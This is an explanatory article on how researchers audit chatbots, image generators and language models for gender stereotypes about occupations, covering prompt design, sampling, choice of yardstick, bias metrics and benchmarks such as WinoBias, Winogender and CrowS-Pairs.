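# Testing generative AI for gender stereotypes about jobs and roles: methods, findings and limits

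## What these audits test and how they are built

Generative AI systems write text or make pictures on request, and many requests involve a person whose gender the user has not specified. A chatbot that writes a story about an engineer has to call the engineer "he", "she" or "they", or avoid pronouns. Researchers, public bodies, trade unions and campaign groups test whether such choices follow gender stereotypes about jobs and roles. They usually do this through an audit, a systematic test of a system from outside. The auditor sends chosen inputs, called prompts, and analyses the outputs.

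One simple audit is to ask a chatbot many times for a short story about a surgeon and count the pronouns. Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories*, did this with four large language models, programs that generate text from patterns learned in huge collections of writing. Each model produced about 500 stories about surgeons. The surgeon was "she" in 36% of stories from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 59% from Meta's model, 64% from Google's and 80% from GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3.5. In US Census data, 18% of surgeons were women. Nurses were "she" in at least 98% of stories from every model, while women made up 88% of nurses in the census data.

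Those stories date from the winter of 2023–24, and newer models have since replaced all four systems, but the surplus of women persists. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found it in ten later models across 106 occupations. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found it in the open model OLMo 3, except in the most male-dominated jobs.

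### Stereotypes, role attribution and harm

*Judicial Gender Stereotyping and Women's Access to Justice* (Birga, 2015), a presentation for the UN human rights office, defined a stereotype as a generalised view of the attributes that members of a group have, or of the roles they do or should perform. Stereotyping is applying such a belief to an individual. EIGE, the European Union's gender equality institute, likewise defines gender stereotyping as ascribing attributes or roles to an individual solely because that person is a woman or a man.

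These definitions apply to people, who hold beliefs, but an auditor of a language model sees only its outputs. A plainer term for these outputs is role attribution, which means a model's assignment of a gender to a job or role, or of a job or role to a gender. If a model writes 500 stories about nurses and makes every nurse female, each story contains a role attribution. No single story is stereotyped or gives evidence of a stereotype, but the pattern across all 500 can be stereotyped.

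The literature distinguishes two kinds of harm. Under the definitions adopted in *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), an automated system causes allocational harm when it distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. It causes representational harm when it portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. A story about a surgeon may contribute to representational harm, but it cannot directly cause allocational harm as a tool that ranks job applicants can. Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 30 gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four offered a technique for measuring or reducing it.

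*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's behaviour from its effects in the world, and counts harm as an effect. It treats stereotyping as a behaviour, which can be flattering or neutral as well as hostile. The harm is the entrenchment of an unjust social hierarchy, which, according to the paper, can begin as soon as the output exists, before it changes any reader's mind. Audits of role attribution measure the behaviour, so a claim about harm needs further argument or evidence.

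### Why one answer proves little

At each step in generating text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely words, with lower values favoring them more. The same prompt can therefore produce a female surgeon on one run and a male surgeon on the next. Image generators usually start from random noise, so their output for the same prompt can vary too.

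If a model makes the surgeon a woman 36% of the time, an auditor needs many stories to estimate that share, because each story shows only one outcome. For a true share $p$ and $n$ independent outputs, the 95% margin of error is roughly $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With an even split and 400 usable stories, the margin is about 5 percentage points, the precision Menz and colleagues planned for when they requested 500 stories and allowed for up to 100 failures. With 100 outputs it is 10 points, and with 12 it is 28. *Generative AI in Medicine*, which generated 100 pictures of doctors per medical specialty, cites an earlier study that examined 12 faces per specialty. A sample that small would miss all but very large gender gaps.

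The formula accounts only for chance variation, not for whether the auditor tested the system that people use. Most audits send prompts through an application programming interface (API), which connects software directly to the model, whereas most of the public uses an app or a website. According to the software company Classmethod, providers give their chat apps a long set of hidden instructions, called a system prompt, while the API leaves that field blank by default. An app may also rewrite a user's request before it reaches an image generator.

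It is uncertain how much the difference between web and API access matters for gender. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of how ChatGPT responds to delusional and conspiratorial thinking, ran 56 long conversations through both the chat interface and the API and found large differences between them. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini moderate sensitive statements differently on the web and through the API. Neither team looked at role attribution. Their results are a reason to be cautious about assuming that API percentages match what a ChatGPT user would see, but we can't tell from them whether API tests would overstate or understate gender stereotyping.

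### The five parts of an audit

Every audit of this kind has a set of prompts, a plan for repeated sampling, a method for identifying gender in the output, a benchmark for comparison and a statistic.

The prompt set determines which jobs an audit tests and how the requests are worded. Menz and colleagues combined ten openings with ten endings to get 100 wordings, but used them for only three professions. Chen and colleagues covered 106 occupations with a single sentence, which asked for the opening of a story and the main character's full name. Their design gives a view of the whole labour market, but the results depend on one phrasing. Small changes in phrasing can change the results. When Menz and colleagues inserted the word "arrogant" before "surgeon" or "doctor", the share of women fell below 12% in every model. Gadhia and colleagues chose their 15 occupations partly on the basis of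 trial runs with the model they were testing, and they warn that this may favour jobs in which it already leaned towards women.

Auditors also try to keep the purpose of the test out of the prompt, since developers train models to answer obvious questions about gender carefully. Chen and colleagues chose storytelling for this reason. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) went further in *Neutrality Bites* and asked for stories about talking animals. They hypothesized that developers had corrected their models for human roles, such as doctors and flight attendants, but not for animal characters, such as bears.

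Repeated sampling requires separate conversations. If a model has just written ten stories about male carpenters in the same conversation, it may vary the gender in the eleventh because of the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues therefore opened 75 new sessions per occupation with each model. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) requested 10,000 worker profiles per occupation from each of three models and 1,000 from a fourth, each in its own session. Audits should also report the temperature. Higher temperatures made female characters less likely in Gadhia and colleagues' workplace narratives, though Finkley and colleagues saw no major effect in their animal stories.

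Reading gender from the output is a common source of error. Pronouns can mislead when a story contains several people, and they may be missing when the worker narrates the story as "I". In a check on stories whose gender they had specified themselves, Gadhia and colleagues found that 15.9% were in the first person and contained no gendered pronoun. They instead used a second language model as a classifier, and its label matched the specified gender in 90.5% of cases. Chen and colleagues inferred gender from the character's name, with 98.8% accuracy on 3,000 stories that they labelled by hand. Finkley and colleagues used pronouns, but with software that works out which character each one refers to. Van der Linden and colleagues requested a form with a field for gender, which removes the need to infer it but makes the model declare a gender that it might otherwise have left unspecified. Pictures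 have no pronouns or names, so the coder has to judge gender by appearance.

The yardstick is the distribution with which the auditor compares the outputs, such as equal shares, labour statistics, or public belief about who does the job. In-Mind's *Blaming the biased bot*, an overview for general readers, notes that some people call any unequal split biased, while others call a split biased only if it departs from the real workforce. GPT-3.5 made 36% of surgeons women, which is less than an equal share but double the workforce share of 18%. Amplification is a gender imbalance larger than the one in the yardstick, as when a model makes 100% of nurses women and the workforce figure is 88%. Overcorrection is a departure from the yardstick in the opposite direction to the stereotype, as when GPT-4 made 80% of surgeons women.

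Finally, a statistic condenses the comparison, and different statistics answer different questions. Menz and colleagues used the chi-squared test, which asks whether a gap is larger than chance would plausibly produce. With 500 stories, a departure of four points from 18% would already pass, so significance alone says little about size. Chen and colleagues measured size by subtracting the yardstick's share of men from the model's share in each occupation and averaging the results:

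$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(P_i^{\text{model}}-P_i^{\text{yardstick}}\right)$$

For OpenAI's GPT-4o, measured against US labour statistics, this came to −0.19, or 19 percentage points fewer men than in the workforce. In an average, surplus women in nursing and surplus men in engineering cancel out, so Chen and colleagues also compared the order of the jobs, from most male to most female. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orders agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. GPT-4o shifted nearly all the jobs towards women but kept much of their order, scoring 0.54 against the workforce and 0.57 against people's ratings of how male each job seems.

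Van der Linden and colleagues capture both features in one regression of the model's shares on the workforce shares. The intercept shows whether a group is over-represented in general, and the slope shows whether differences between jobs grow (above 1) or shrink (below 1). With a slope of 2 on the log-odds scale, no general shift and a midpoint of 50%, a job with 80% women (odds of four to one) would appear in the outputs with 94% women (sixteen to one), and a job with 20% women would appear with 6%. The team also measured how much the outputs varied within each job, and found that the models mostly gave an occupation one dominant gender and repeated it.

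### From job to gender, and from gender to job

In the surgeon test, the prompt names the job and the output supplies the gender. Tests in the other direction state or imply a gender and examine which job, role or description the model gives. Kotek and Dockum (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, gave four models of the time sentences such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. The models were three to six times more likely to pick the occupation that stereotypically matched the pronoun.

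More recent tests in this direction use matched prompts that differ only in gender. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories for a daughter or a son and analysed 62,873 of them. The stories for sons emphasised agency more, and communion (warmth and connection with others) less, than the stories for daughters. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* describes a test in which only the user's name changes, such as from Jack to Jill. Auditors using matched prompts don't need labour statistics as a benchmark, because they compare the answers to one prompt with the answers to the other.

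Results in one direction do not predict results in the other. Gadhia and colleagues ran the same worker profiles with and without a stated gender. When the profiles stated the gender, the training that follows a model's initial learning from text increased the variety of content in stories about men much more than in stories about women. When the model supplied the gender, that difference largely disappeared.

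### From word embeddings to chatbots

The earliest studies examined word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that the difference between the numbers for "man" and "woman" was close to the difference between those for "computer programmer" and "homemaker". A year later Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted a psychological test of implicit associations to embeddings, and in 2018 Garg and colleagues used embeddings to trace a hundred years of gender and ethnic stereotypes. Embeddings were the subject of 54 of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed in 2020. This work was limited because embeddings are a component inside other systems, and people don't use them directly. Blodgett and colleagues found that papers often justified studying embeddings by citing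 effects that nobody had measured, such as effects on the filtering of CVs.

Sentence tests came closer to real use. Some, such as WinoBias and Winogender, require a program to decide which worker a pronoun refers to. Others compare a model's responses to paired sentences. The University of Edinburgh's *Gendered by Design* describes a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, whose pairs include "I vacuumed the entire house" followed by "he said" or "she said". Its developers ran it on 24 models in 30 languages. Chatbots and image generators then gave auditors finished stories and pictures like those users see, and the results no longer all showed a skew in the same direction. Chatbots put many female surgeons in their stories, while *Seeing Is Believing*, a study of AI-generated pictures of medical specialists, found that women were underrepresented among the surgeons compared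 with UK trainees.

### What a man/woman coding leaves out

Most of these audits sort people into men and women, largely because the statistics they compare against do. US labour statistics do not report non-binary workers, so van der Linden and colleagues had no figure for comparison, and Gadhia and colleagues used binary coding for the same reason. An audit built this way cannot detect whether a model ever portrays a non-binary engineer. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), which counts "they" alongside "he" and "she", found that none of the models it covers produced newer pronouns such as "xe" unless the prompt already contained them.

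Binary coding also discards the cases in which a model avoids gender. These made up 1.5% of stories in Menz and colleagues' first round, too few to matter, but the majority of Finkley and colleagues' 23,800 animal stories, where 38% used neutral pronouns, nearly always "it", and 19% used none. Another 40.6% had a masculine animal and 2.2% a feminine one, so a count of only those two groups would report 95% masculine. An earlier survey gave nearly the same prompt to 1,327 readers of a data journalism site, of whom 39.9% made the animal masculine and 13.4% feminine. The models' masculine share was about the same, but they produced fewer feminine animals and more stories with "it" or no pronoun, a difference that is visible only if the coding includes those two categories.

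## Choosing a yardstick: equal shares, labour statistics or public belief

A count of women and men in a model's outputs shows bias only when compared with another distribution. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson described three ways a search engine could represent women and men in its image results for an occupation. It could exaggerate the stereotype, match the real workforce, or show equal numbers of each. They declined to recommend one.

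Auditors of generative AI still disagree about which yardstick to use. *Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that image generation has no standard definition of gender bias and catalogues nearly 40 ways to measure it. Four compare the generated shares of women and men with real-world shares. Most of the others that count gender measure the distance from an even split or compare women with men directly.

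### Equal shares

Equal shares are the easiest yardstick to apply, because they require no data and are the same for every job and country. They also express an ideal that a model should favour neither women nor men when the user hasn't specified a gender, since both can do the job. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024), an audit of three image generators, argues that these tools "should aspire to shape a better future" instead of reflecting today's biases.

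In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh (2020) tested how Google Translate rendered the Hungarian pronoun "ő", which means both "he" and "she", in sentences such as "ő egy orvos" (he/she is a doctor). They reject equal shares as a yardstick. Most occupations are not evenly split between women and men, so in their view a departure from 50:50 may only reflect society. They count a translation as biased if it amplifies existing segregation.

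Equal shares may also conflict with what users want. Participants in Kay and colleagues' study rated search results higher in quality when they showed more men in male-dominated occupations and more women in female-dominated ones. How much this matters depends on the use. Half the firefighters in a children's story can be women without misleading anyone, but the same split would be inaccurate in an illustration of the current workforce.

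### Labour statistics

An auditor who claims that a model exaggerates gender differences in jobs needs a measure of the real differences, usually taken from labour statistics. These vary by country. Farkas and Németh found that Google Translate chose the wrong pronoun, meaning the one for the minority gender in that occupation, in 35% of occupations by Hungarian census data and 44% by US data. The US data covered fewer occupations, which may explain part of the difference.

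*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) scored image generators against both US and global figures. Google's Imagen 4 Fast amplified gender imbalances by 0.6% against the US figures and reduced them by 2.0% against the global ones. Both results are close to zero, but a test that required no amplification would fail the model on the US figures and pass it on the global ones. Most prompts don't name a country, so it is unclear which figures apply. Van der Linden and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for workers "in the United States".

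The figure also depends on how statisticians group jobs. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, asked four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of a "cleaner". In US statistics, about 29% of janitors and building cleaners are women, compared with about 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. The models drew women in 8% to 20% of the pictures. Even 20% falls short by 9 percentage points against the janitor figure, 26 against the average and 69 against the maid figure. The 48% figure for "scientist" likewise combines physicists (about 20% women) with psychologists (about 75%).

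Even a generator that matches the right labour figure may not be fair. Women are 4% of US construction workers in Gupta and Brown's data, so a generator that matched the workforce would draw a man 96 times in 100. A user who asked for a few pictures would probably see only men, which fits the stereotype. Under Birga's definition, an accurate generalisation about the roles that members of a group perform can still be a stereotype. Van der Linden and colleagues compare models with labour statistics but treat the statistics as a description, not an ideal, because matching them can make existing inequities seem natural.

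The choice between these two yardsticks can decide whether a newer model counts as an improvement. Gupta and Brown found that the average distance from an even split was almost the same for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (28.9 points) and the much later Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (29.1). Against labour statistics, the average shortfall of women fell from 27.1 points to 20.4. For this pair of models, the claim in the paper's title holds only when they are measured against equal shares. The two measures can give different results because some changes, such as raising women's share of generated nurses from 60% to 85%, bring a model closer to the workforce but further from an even split.

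### Public belief

Beliefs about jobs mostly agree with labour statistics, so a model that follows one will roughly follow the other. Where they differ, survey data can show which one the model is closer to. Kotek, Dockum and Sun found that the models they tested in 2023 matched people's beliefs more closely than they matched US labour statistics. Farkas and Németh had a sample of 1,000 Hungarian adults rate 100 occupations. The pronoun Google Translate chose disagreed with the census majority for 30% of these occupations, but with the survey for only 20%. In Chen and colleagues' test, all ten models ranked the jobs in an order closer to the human ratings than to the workforce data.

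Bas (2024), in *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs*, reached the opposite conclusion. Bas had five OpenAI models label the subject of sentences such as "Accountant maintains financial records and prepares budgets" as male or female, and all five models' labels were closer to US statistics than to public perception. Bas used the same ratings as Chen and colleagues, collected in 2003, but compared them differently. Bas's measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, depends on how large each share is, while the rank correlation depends only on the order of the jobs. Bas's ratings also covered 404 occupations and the statistics 316, so the two averages come from different lists. These differences make the result weak evidence against the other three.

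There is a further difficulty in that surveys of "belief" measure two different things. Kay and colleagues asked people what percentage of workers in an occupation were women, and the answers were quite accurate ($R^2$ of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The 2003 survey instead asked people to rate occupations from 1 (female) to 7 (male). Chen and colleagues converted each rating to a percentage:

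$$\text{male share}=\frac{\text{rating}-1}{6}\times 100\%$$

A rating of 7 becomes 100% men, but someone who gives carpenters a 7 may not believe that every carpenter is a man. When Farkas and Németh asked their respondents how they had decided, only 20% said they had based their ratings on the proportions of women and men. Most of the others had thought about the abilities or personality the job requires. Ratings like these can rank jobs from most feminine to most masculine, but they are a poor basis for measuring a gap in percentage points.

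Matching equal shares or the workforce can be a goal, but a close match with public belief is a sign that the model has picked up the stereotype.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure is the share of women in the outputs minus their share in the yardstick:

$$\text{gap}=P_{\text{output}}-P_{\text{yardstick}}$$

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that women make up 30% of workers in an occupation and a generator shows 5 women in 100 images. The gap is −25 percentage points against labour statistics and −45 against equal shares. If people believed that 20% of the workers were women, the gap against public belief would be −15.

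A measure of amplification asks instead whether the outputs are more lopsided than the yardstick. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, used this formula, in which $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ the percentage in the yardstick:

$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

In the example, $A=45-20=25$ points. Contreras divides the two distances instead of subtracting them, which puts the outputs 45/20 = 2.25 times as far from an even split as the workforce, an amplification of 125%. A headline could report either 25 points or 125%.

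The subtraction formula is misleading when the model reverses an occupation's majority gender. GPT-4 made 80% of its surgeons women, against 18% in the workforce figures that Menz and colleagues used. The formula gives $30-32=-2$, a slight reduction in bias, although the two percentages differ by 62 points. Seshadri and colleagues leave such occupations out of their average, so their score does not measure this kind of overcorrection.

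One study compared Stable Diffusion's outputs with its training images to test whether the model adds to the bias in its data. At first, the model seemed to amplify bias by an average of 12.57 points across 62 occupations. But captions in the training data tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. They did so for 68% of the female mechanics and only 30% of the male ones, whereas the test prompts never mentioned gender. When the researchers used only training images whose captions resembled the prompts and left gender out, the amplification fell to 4.35 points, so about two thirds of the apparent effect had come from the choice of comparison.

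An overall surplus of one gender can also distort the score. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) examines an earlier metric on a collection of photographs with about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appeared in 56% of the pictures with ovens, so the metric classed ovens as associated with men, even though men's share of the whole collection was much higher. A model then lowered men's share of the oven pictures by 10 points, which strengthened the link between women and ovens, but the metric counted this as a reduction in bias.

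### Sample size

The 5% in the invented example is only an estimate of how often the generator draws women. The simple margin of error in the previous section works badly for shares near 0% or 100%, and with no women in the sample it is zero, as if the auditor were certain. The Wilson interval handles these cases better. For an observed share $\hat p$ in $n$ independent images, with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, it runs between the two values of

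$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 5 women in 100 images, this gives an interval of about 2% to 11%. The shortfall against labour statistics is therefore about 19 to 28 points, which chance does not plausibly explain. The interval does not include uncertainty about the yardstick, which for cleaners was far larger than the uncertainty due to chance.

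Now suppose the auditor makes only five images and all five show men. This is much weaker evidence than 5 women in 100, even though the share of women is lower. A generator that drew women 30% of the time would produce five men in a row about one time in six ($0.7^5\approx0.17$). The Wilson interval for the share of women runs from 0% to 43%, so it includes the workforce share.

The problem grows with the number of occupations. If an auditor tested 20 jobs with 30% women, using five images for each, a generator that matched the workforce would, on average, show only men for three or four of them. A report that included only those jobs would make the generator look heavily biased. This is a particular risk in small image tests, including some by companies. For an occupation with 30% women, an all-male result becomes less than 5% likely once there are nine images. For one with 10% women, that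 takes 29 images.

### One dominant answer

A model can learn the workforce shares correctly and still exaggerate them. Suppose it has learned that 70% of the people in an occupation are men, and has to guess the gender of one worker. It will be right 70% of the time if it always guesses "man", but only $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$ of the time if it guesses "man" 70% of the time and "woman" 30% of the time. The best guess for any one worker is therefore the most common gender, but making that guess for 100 workers produces 100 men instead of 70.

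The temperature setting can push a model towards this result. When the choice depends on a single word, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds, which turns 70:30 into about 84:16. At temperatures close to zero, the model nearly always gives the majority answer. Even at default settings, the chatbots that van der Linden and colleagues audited mostly used one gender per occupation.

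Farkas and Németh argue that a system limited to one answer should be tested differently. If 60% of workers are women, "she" leaves out the other 40%, and "he" leaves out 60%. Since any single pronoun leaves out at least 40%, they count only the error above that minimum and divide it by the minimum, which gives $(60-40)/40=0.5$ for "he" and zero for "she". This is fair for a translator that has to choose one pronoun for one sentence, but too lenient for a generator that makes thousands of pictures, because all-female output would score zero despite overstating women's share by 40 percentage points.

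### Averages that hide opposite errors

Suppose a generator draws only women for an occupation that is 80% women and only men for one that is 20% women. The gaps are +20 and −20 points, which average to zero. Half of all the people it draws are women, so the total also looks balanced.

In Contreras's study, each model received 25 prompts for stereotypically female jobs, 25 for stereotypically male jobs and 25 for jobs without a strong stereotype.

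| Model | Men in female-typed jobs | Men in other jobs | Men in male-typed jobs | Men overall | Amplification against US data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-4 | 4% | 40% | 96% | 46.7% | +43.8% |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 24% | 60% | 88% | 57.3% | +0.6% |
| Nova Canvas | 37.5% | 44% | 64% | 48.6% | −58.5% |

Runway's Gen-4 is about as balanced as Amazon's Nova Canvas in its overall share of men, yet it had the highest amplification of the 13 models and Nova Canvas had the lowest. The amplification score is also an average, so it too can hide opposing results. Imagen 4 Fast's score of +0.6% combines an increase of about 22% in male-typed jobs with a decrease of about 21% in female-typed ones.

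*The Digital Mirror* (2025), which used Finnish statistics, reports that women made up 53% of the people in work pictures from the generator Ideogram and calls this fair to both genders. The share was 98% in occupations where more than 90% of workers are women and 8% in those where fewer than 10% are. These two shares match the Finnish workforce well, but a generator that ignored occupation could equally have produced the overall 53%.

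Auditors can keep positive and negative gaps from cancelling out by averaging their absolute values, but chance errors then no longer cancel out either. With 25 images per occupation, a generator equally likely to show a woman or a man in every job would still have an average gap of about 8 percentage points from equal shares.

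## Sentence tests: pronouns and forced choices

In a sentence test, an auditor gives a model one or two short sentences and records which of a few possible answers it favours. Many of these tests use matched prompts in which only the pronoun changes, so the auditor can compare the answers with each other instead of with an outside benchmark.

### One sentence in four versions

Kotek and Dockum ask who was late in the sentence "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late". Grammatically, "she" could be either person. The doctor may have called to ask where the nurse was, or to warn the nurse of a delay.

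A model that answers "the nurse" may be relying on a stereotype, favouring the noun closest to the pronoun, or treating the junior person as more likely to get a call about lateness. To separate these explanations, the auditor swaps the two workers and then the pronoun, which gives four versions of the sentence. The table shows how a model would answer if it followed only one rule.

| Sentence | Follows the stereotype | Picks the grammatical subject | Picks the junior worker |
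|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late | nurse | doctor | nurse |
| The nurse phoned the doctor because she was late | nurse | nurse | nurse |
| The doctor phoned the nurse because he was late | doctor | doctor | nurse |
| The nurse phoned the doctor because he was late | doctor | nurse | nurse |

The answer depends on the pronoun only if the model relies on the stereotype. A model that answered "the nurse" all four times would show an assumption about nurses, but not about women.

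### WinoBias and Winogender

These tests grew out of the Winograd schema, a puzzle that checks whether a computer can use common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" means the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. In 2018 two teams independently wrote versions about workers to test coreference systems, programs that determine which words in a text refer to the same person.

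*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations. Unlike the doctor and nurse sentence, each has a correct answer. In "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients", common sense suggests that "she" is the physician. In other sentences, grammar alone determines the answer. The correct answer fits the stereotype in half of the sentences and goes against it in the other half. The stereotype for each job is based on US labour statistics. A system passes if it is equally accurate on both halves.

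All three systems the team tested failed. Their F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100, was on average 21.1 points higher on the stereotypical half. The team then retrained two systems on extra text with the genders swapped and replaced some biased resources the systems relied on. For the most advanced system, this cut the gap on the common-sense sentences from 26.6 points to 1.1. Its average score on those sentences hardly changed, because it lost about as much accuracy on the stereotypical ones as it gained on the others.

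*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced Winogender, a set of 720 test sentences. Each sentence mentions a person in one of 60 occupations and a second person, such as a passenger or just "someone", and uses "he", "she" or "they" to refer to one of them. In one sentence, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", so "she" has to be the paramedic. In another version, "she" was already dead, so "she" has to be the passenger. Human readers gave the intended answer 94.9% of the time.

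Changing "he" to "she" should never change which person a system links the pronoun to, but it did in 68% of sentence pairs for a system built on hand-written rules, 28% for a statistical system and 13% for a neural network. For "manager", the gender imbalance grew at each step. Women were 38.5% of US managers but only about 5% of the managers in the web news gender counts that the systems used, and none of the three systems ever linked a female pronoun to the manager.

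Both teams warned that their tests can reveal bias but cannot prove that a system is free of it. The test items can also be faulty. *WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) corrected typing errors in Winogender and sentences that broke Winogender's own template rules.

Researchers still use both sets. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) ran them on small open models and compared each model's confidence in its answers with how often it was right. On Winogender, GPT-J-6B had the smallest overall gap between the two, but its gap was substantially larger for female pronouns. Models this small are a poor guide to the far larger ones behind today's leading chatbots. Another test, *GRUFF* (2026), measures how often models link a German pronoun to an occupation even though the article and noun indicate a different grammatical gender.

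### New sentences for chatbots

Larger models may have seen WinoBias in training, because it has been public since 2018. Kotek and Dockum cite a test in which GPT-4 got 26% of the anti-stereotypical questions wrong, compared with 8% of the stereotypical ones. If GPT-4 had memorised some of the answers, its error rates on unfamiliar sentences could be higher, or the gap between them could be wider.

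They therefore wrote 15 new sentences, each in four versions. They paired a job that people rate as typically male with one they rate as typically female, such as pilot and flight attendant or carpenter and interior decorator. They published only one version of each sentence, to make the set harder for future models to learn. The four chatbots, all released in 2023, each answered all 60 questions three times, always in a new session.

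The chatbots were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male job when it was "he". The order in which the two workers were mentioned made no significant difference. In a control test, first names showed whom the pronoun referred to, as in "John, the doctor, phoned Mary, the nurse". At least 97% of the time, the chatbots chose the person whose name fitted the pronoun, even when this went against the stereotype, so they could follow clear information.

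The chatbots matched public belief more closely than they matched US labour statistics, mostly because of the sentences with "he". For these, the chatbots' ranking of jobs had a Kendall's tau of 0.67 with people's ratings and 0.50 with the statistics. For "she", the two figures were almost the same, at 0.49 and 0.46. In the sentences with "she", the chatbots chose typically female jobs more often, and typically male jobs less often, than either the ratings or the statistics would predict. They did not show a similar exaggeration for men.

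### How the chatbots justified their choices

Only 5% of the first answers mentioned that the sentence was ambiguous. Kotek and Dockum then asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person instead. Three of the chatbots answered yes in 64% to 85% of cases, while the fourth answered no in 72%.

Many of the explanations were wrong. About a fifth cited grammar, for example a rule that a pronoun refers to the subject or to the nearest noun, although the pronoun in each of these sentences is grammatically ambiguous. In one sentence, a teaching assistant reminds a professor that "he" can't go home until the grading is finished. A chatbot chose the professor and gave the reason that "professor" was the closest noun. When the pronoun was "she", it chose the teaching assistant and gave the same reason, although "professor" was still closer.

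Depending on the chatbot, 6% to 16% of explanations relied openly on gender. One explanation was that "she" had to be the nurse because the nurse was the only female person in the sentence. Another included the possibility that "he" was not the movie director, but only by adding a husband for the fashion model, whom the sentence did not mention.

Kotek and Dockum call these explanations rationalisations. A chatbot produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, so a plausible explanation is not evidence of how it reached its answer. The fact that its answer changes when only the pronoun changes is much better evidence.

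### Managers and assistants in Italian

Giachino, Rondina and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test in Italian. Many Italian job titles reveal the worker's gender, so the team chose three pairs of titles that were as gender-neutral as possible, each with a senior and a junior role: manager and assistant, head teacher and teacher, and chef and sous-chef.

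They wrote five sentences about everyday events at work, such as a late arrival, a proposal or an award. Combining these with three job pairs, two word orders and two pronouns gave 60 prompts. They sent each prompt 30 times to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 30 times to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash through the API, which produced 3,600 responses. Every prompt ended with a request for a short answer, to discourage evasive replies. They left out replies that did not name a role, which were less than 2% of the total.

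The results were most striking for the manager and the assistant. When the pronoun was "she", Gemini chose the assistant in 100% of cases and ChatGPT in 97%. These figures need to be compared with the results for "he". The table gives the share of answers in which each model chose the senior role.

| Senior role | Gemini, "he" | Gemini, "she" | ChatGPT, "he" | ChatGPT, "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
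| Manager | 69% | 0% | 94% | 3% |
| Head teacher | 36% | 0% | 32% | 7% |
| Chef | 54% | 7% | 62% | 11% |

Changing the pronoun from "she" to "he" raised the share of answers that chose the manager by 91 percentage points for ChatGPT and 69 for Gemini, so by this measure ChatGPT relied more on gender. Gemini chose the assistant for "she" slightly more often than ChatGPT did (100% against 97%), but it also chose the assistant for "he" in 31% of cases, so part of its result is a general preference for that answer. For the head teacher and the teacher, the effect of gender was smaller, and both models chose the teacher about two thirds of the time even when the pronoun was "he".

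The direction was the same for all three pairs and both models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the test covers less than the number 3,600 suggests. Repeating a prompt thirty times gives a precise estimate for that prompt but adds no new jobs or situations. The results come from three pairs of jobs and five sentences, and both models are now old.

### Comparing the probability of two sentences

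Auditors can also test a model without asking it a question, by taking two sentences that differ only in the group they mention and calculating which one the model assigns a higher probability. This requires access to the model's probabilities, so it works best with open models, which researchers can run themselves.

Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) paid online workers in the United States to write such pairs for *CrowS-Pairs*. The final set has 1,508 pairs about nine kinds of bias, and 262 are about gender. In one pair, the first sentence describes a discovery "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and in the other the astrophysicist is male.

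The test cannot simply compare the probabilities of "female" and "male" in that position, because one word may just be more common in the training data. The auditor instead keeps the word that differs in place and hides one of the shared words. The model gives a probability for the hidden word based on the rest of the sentence. The auditor repeats this for every shared word $u_i$ and adds up the logarithms:

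$$\text{score}(S)=\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid \text{all other words in } S)$$

The final result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotypical sentence has the higher score. A model without these stereotypes should get about 50%.
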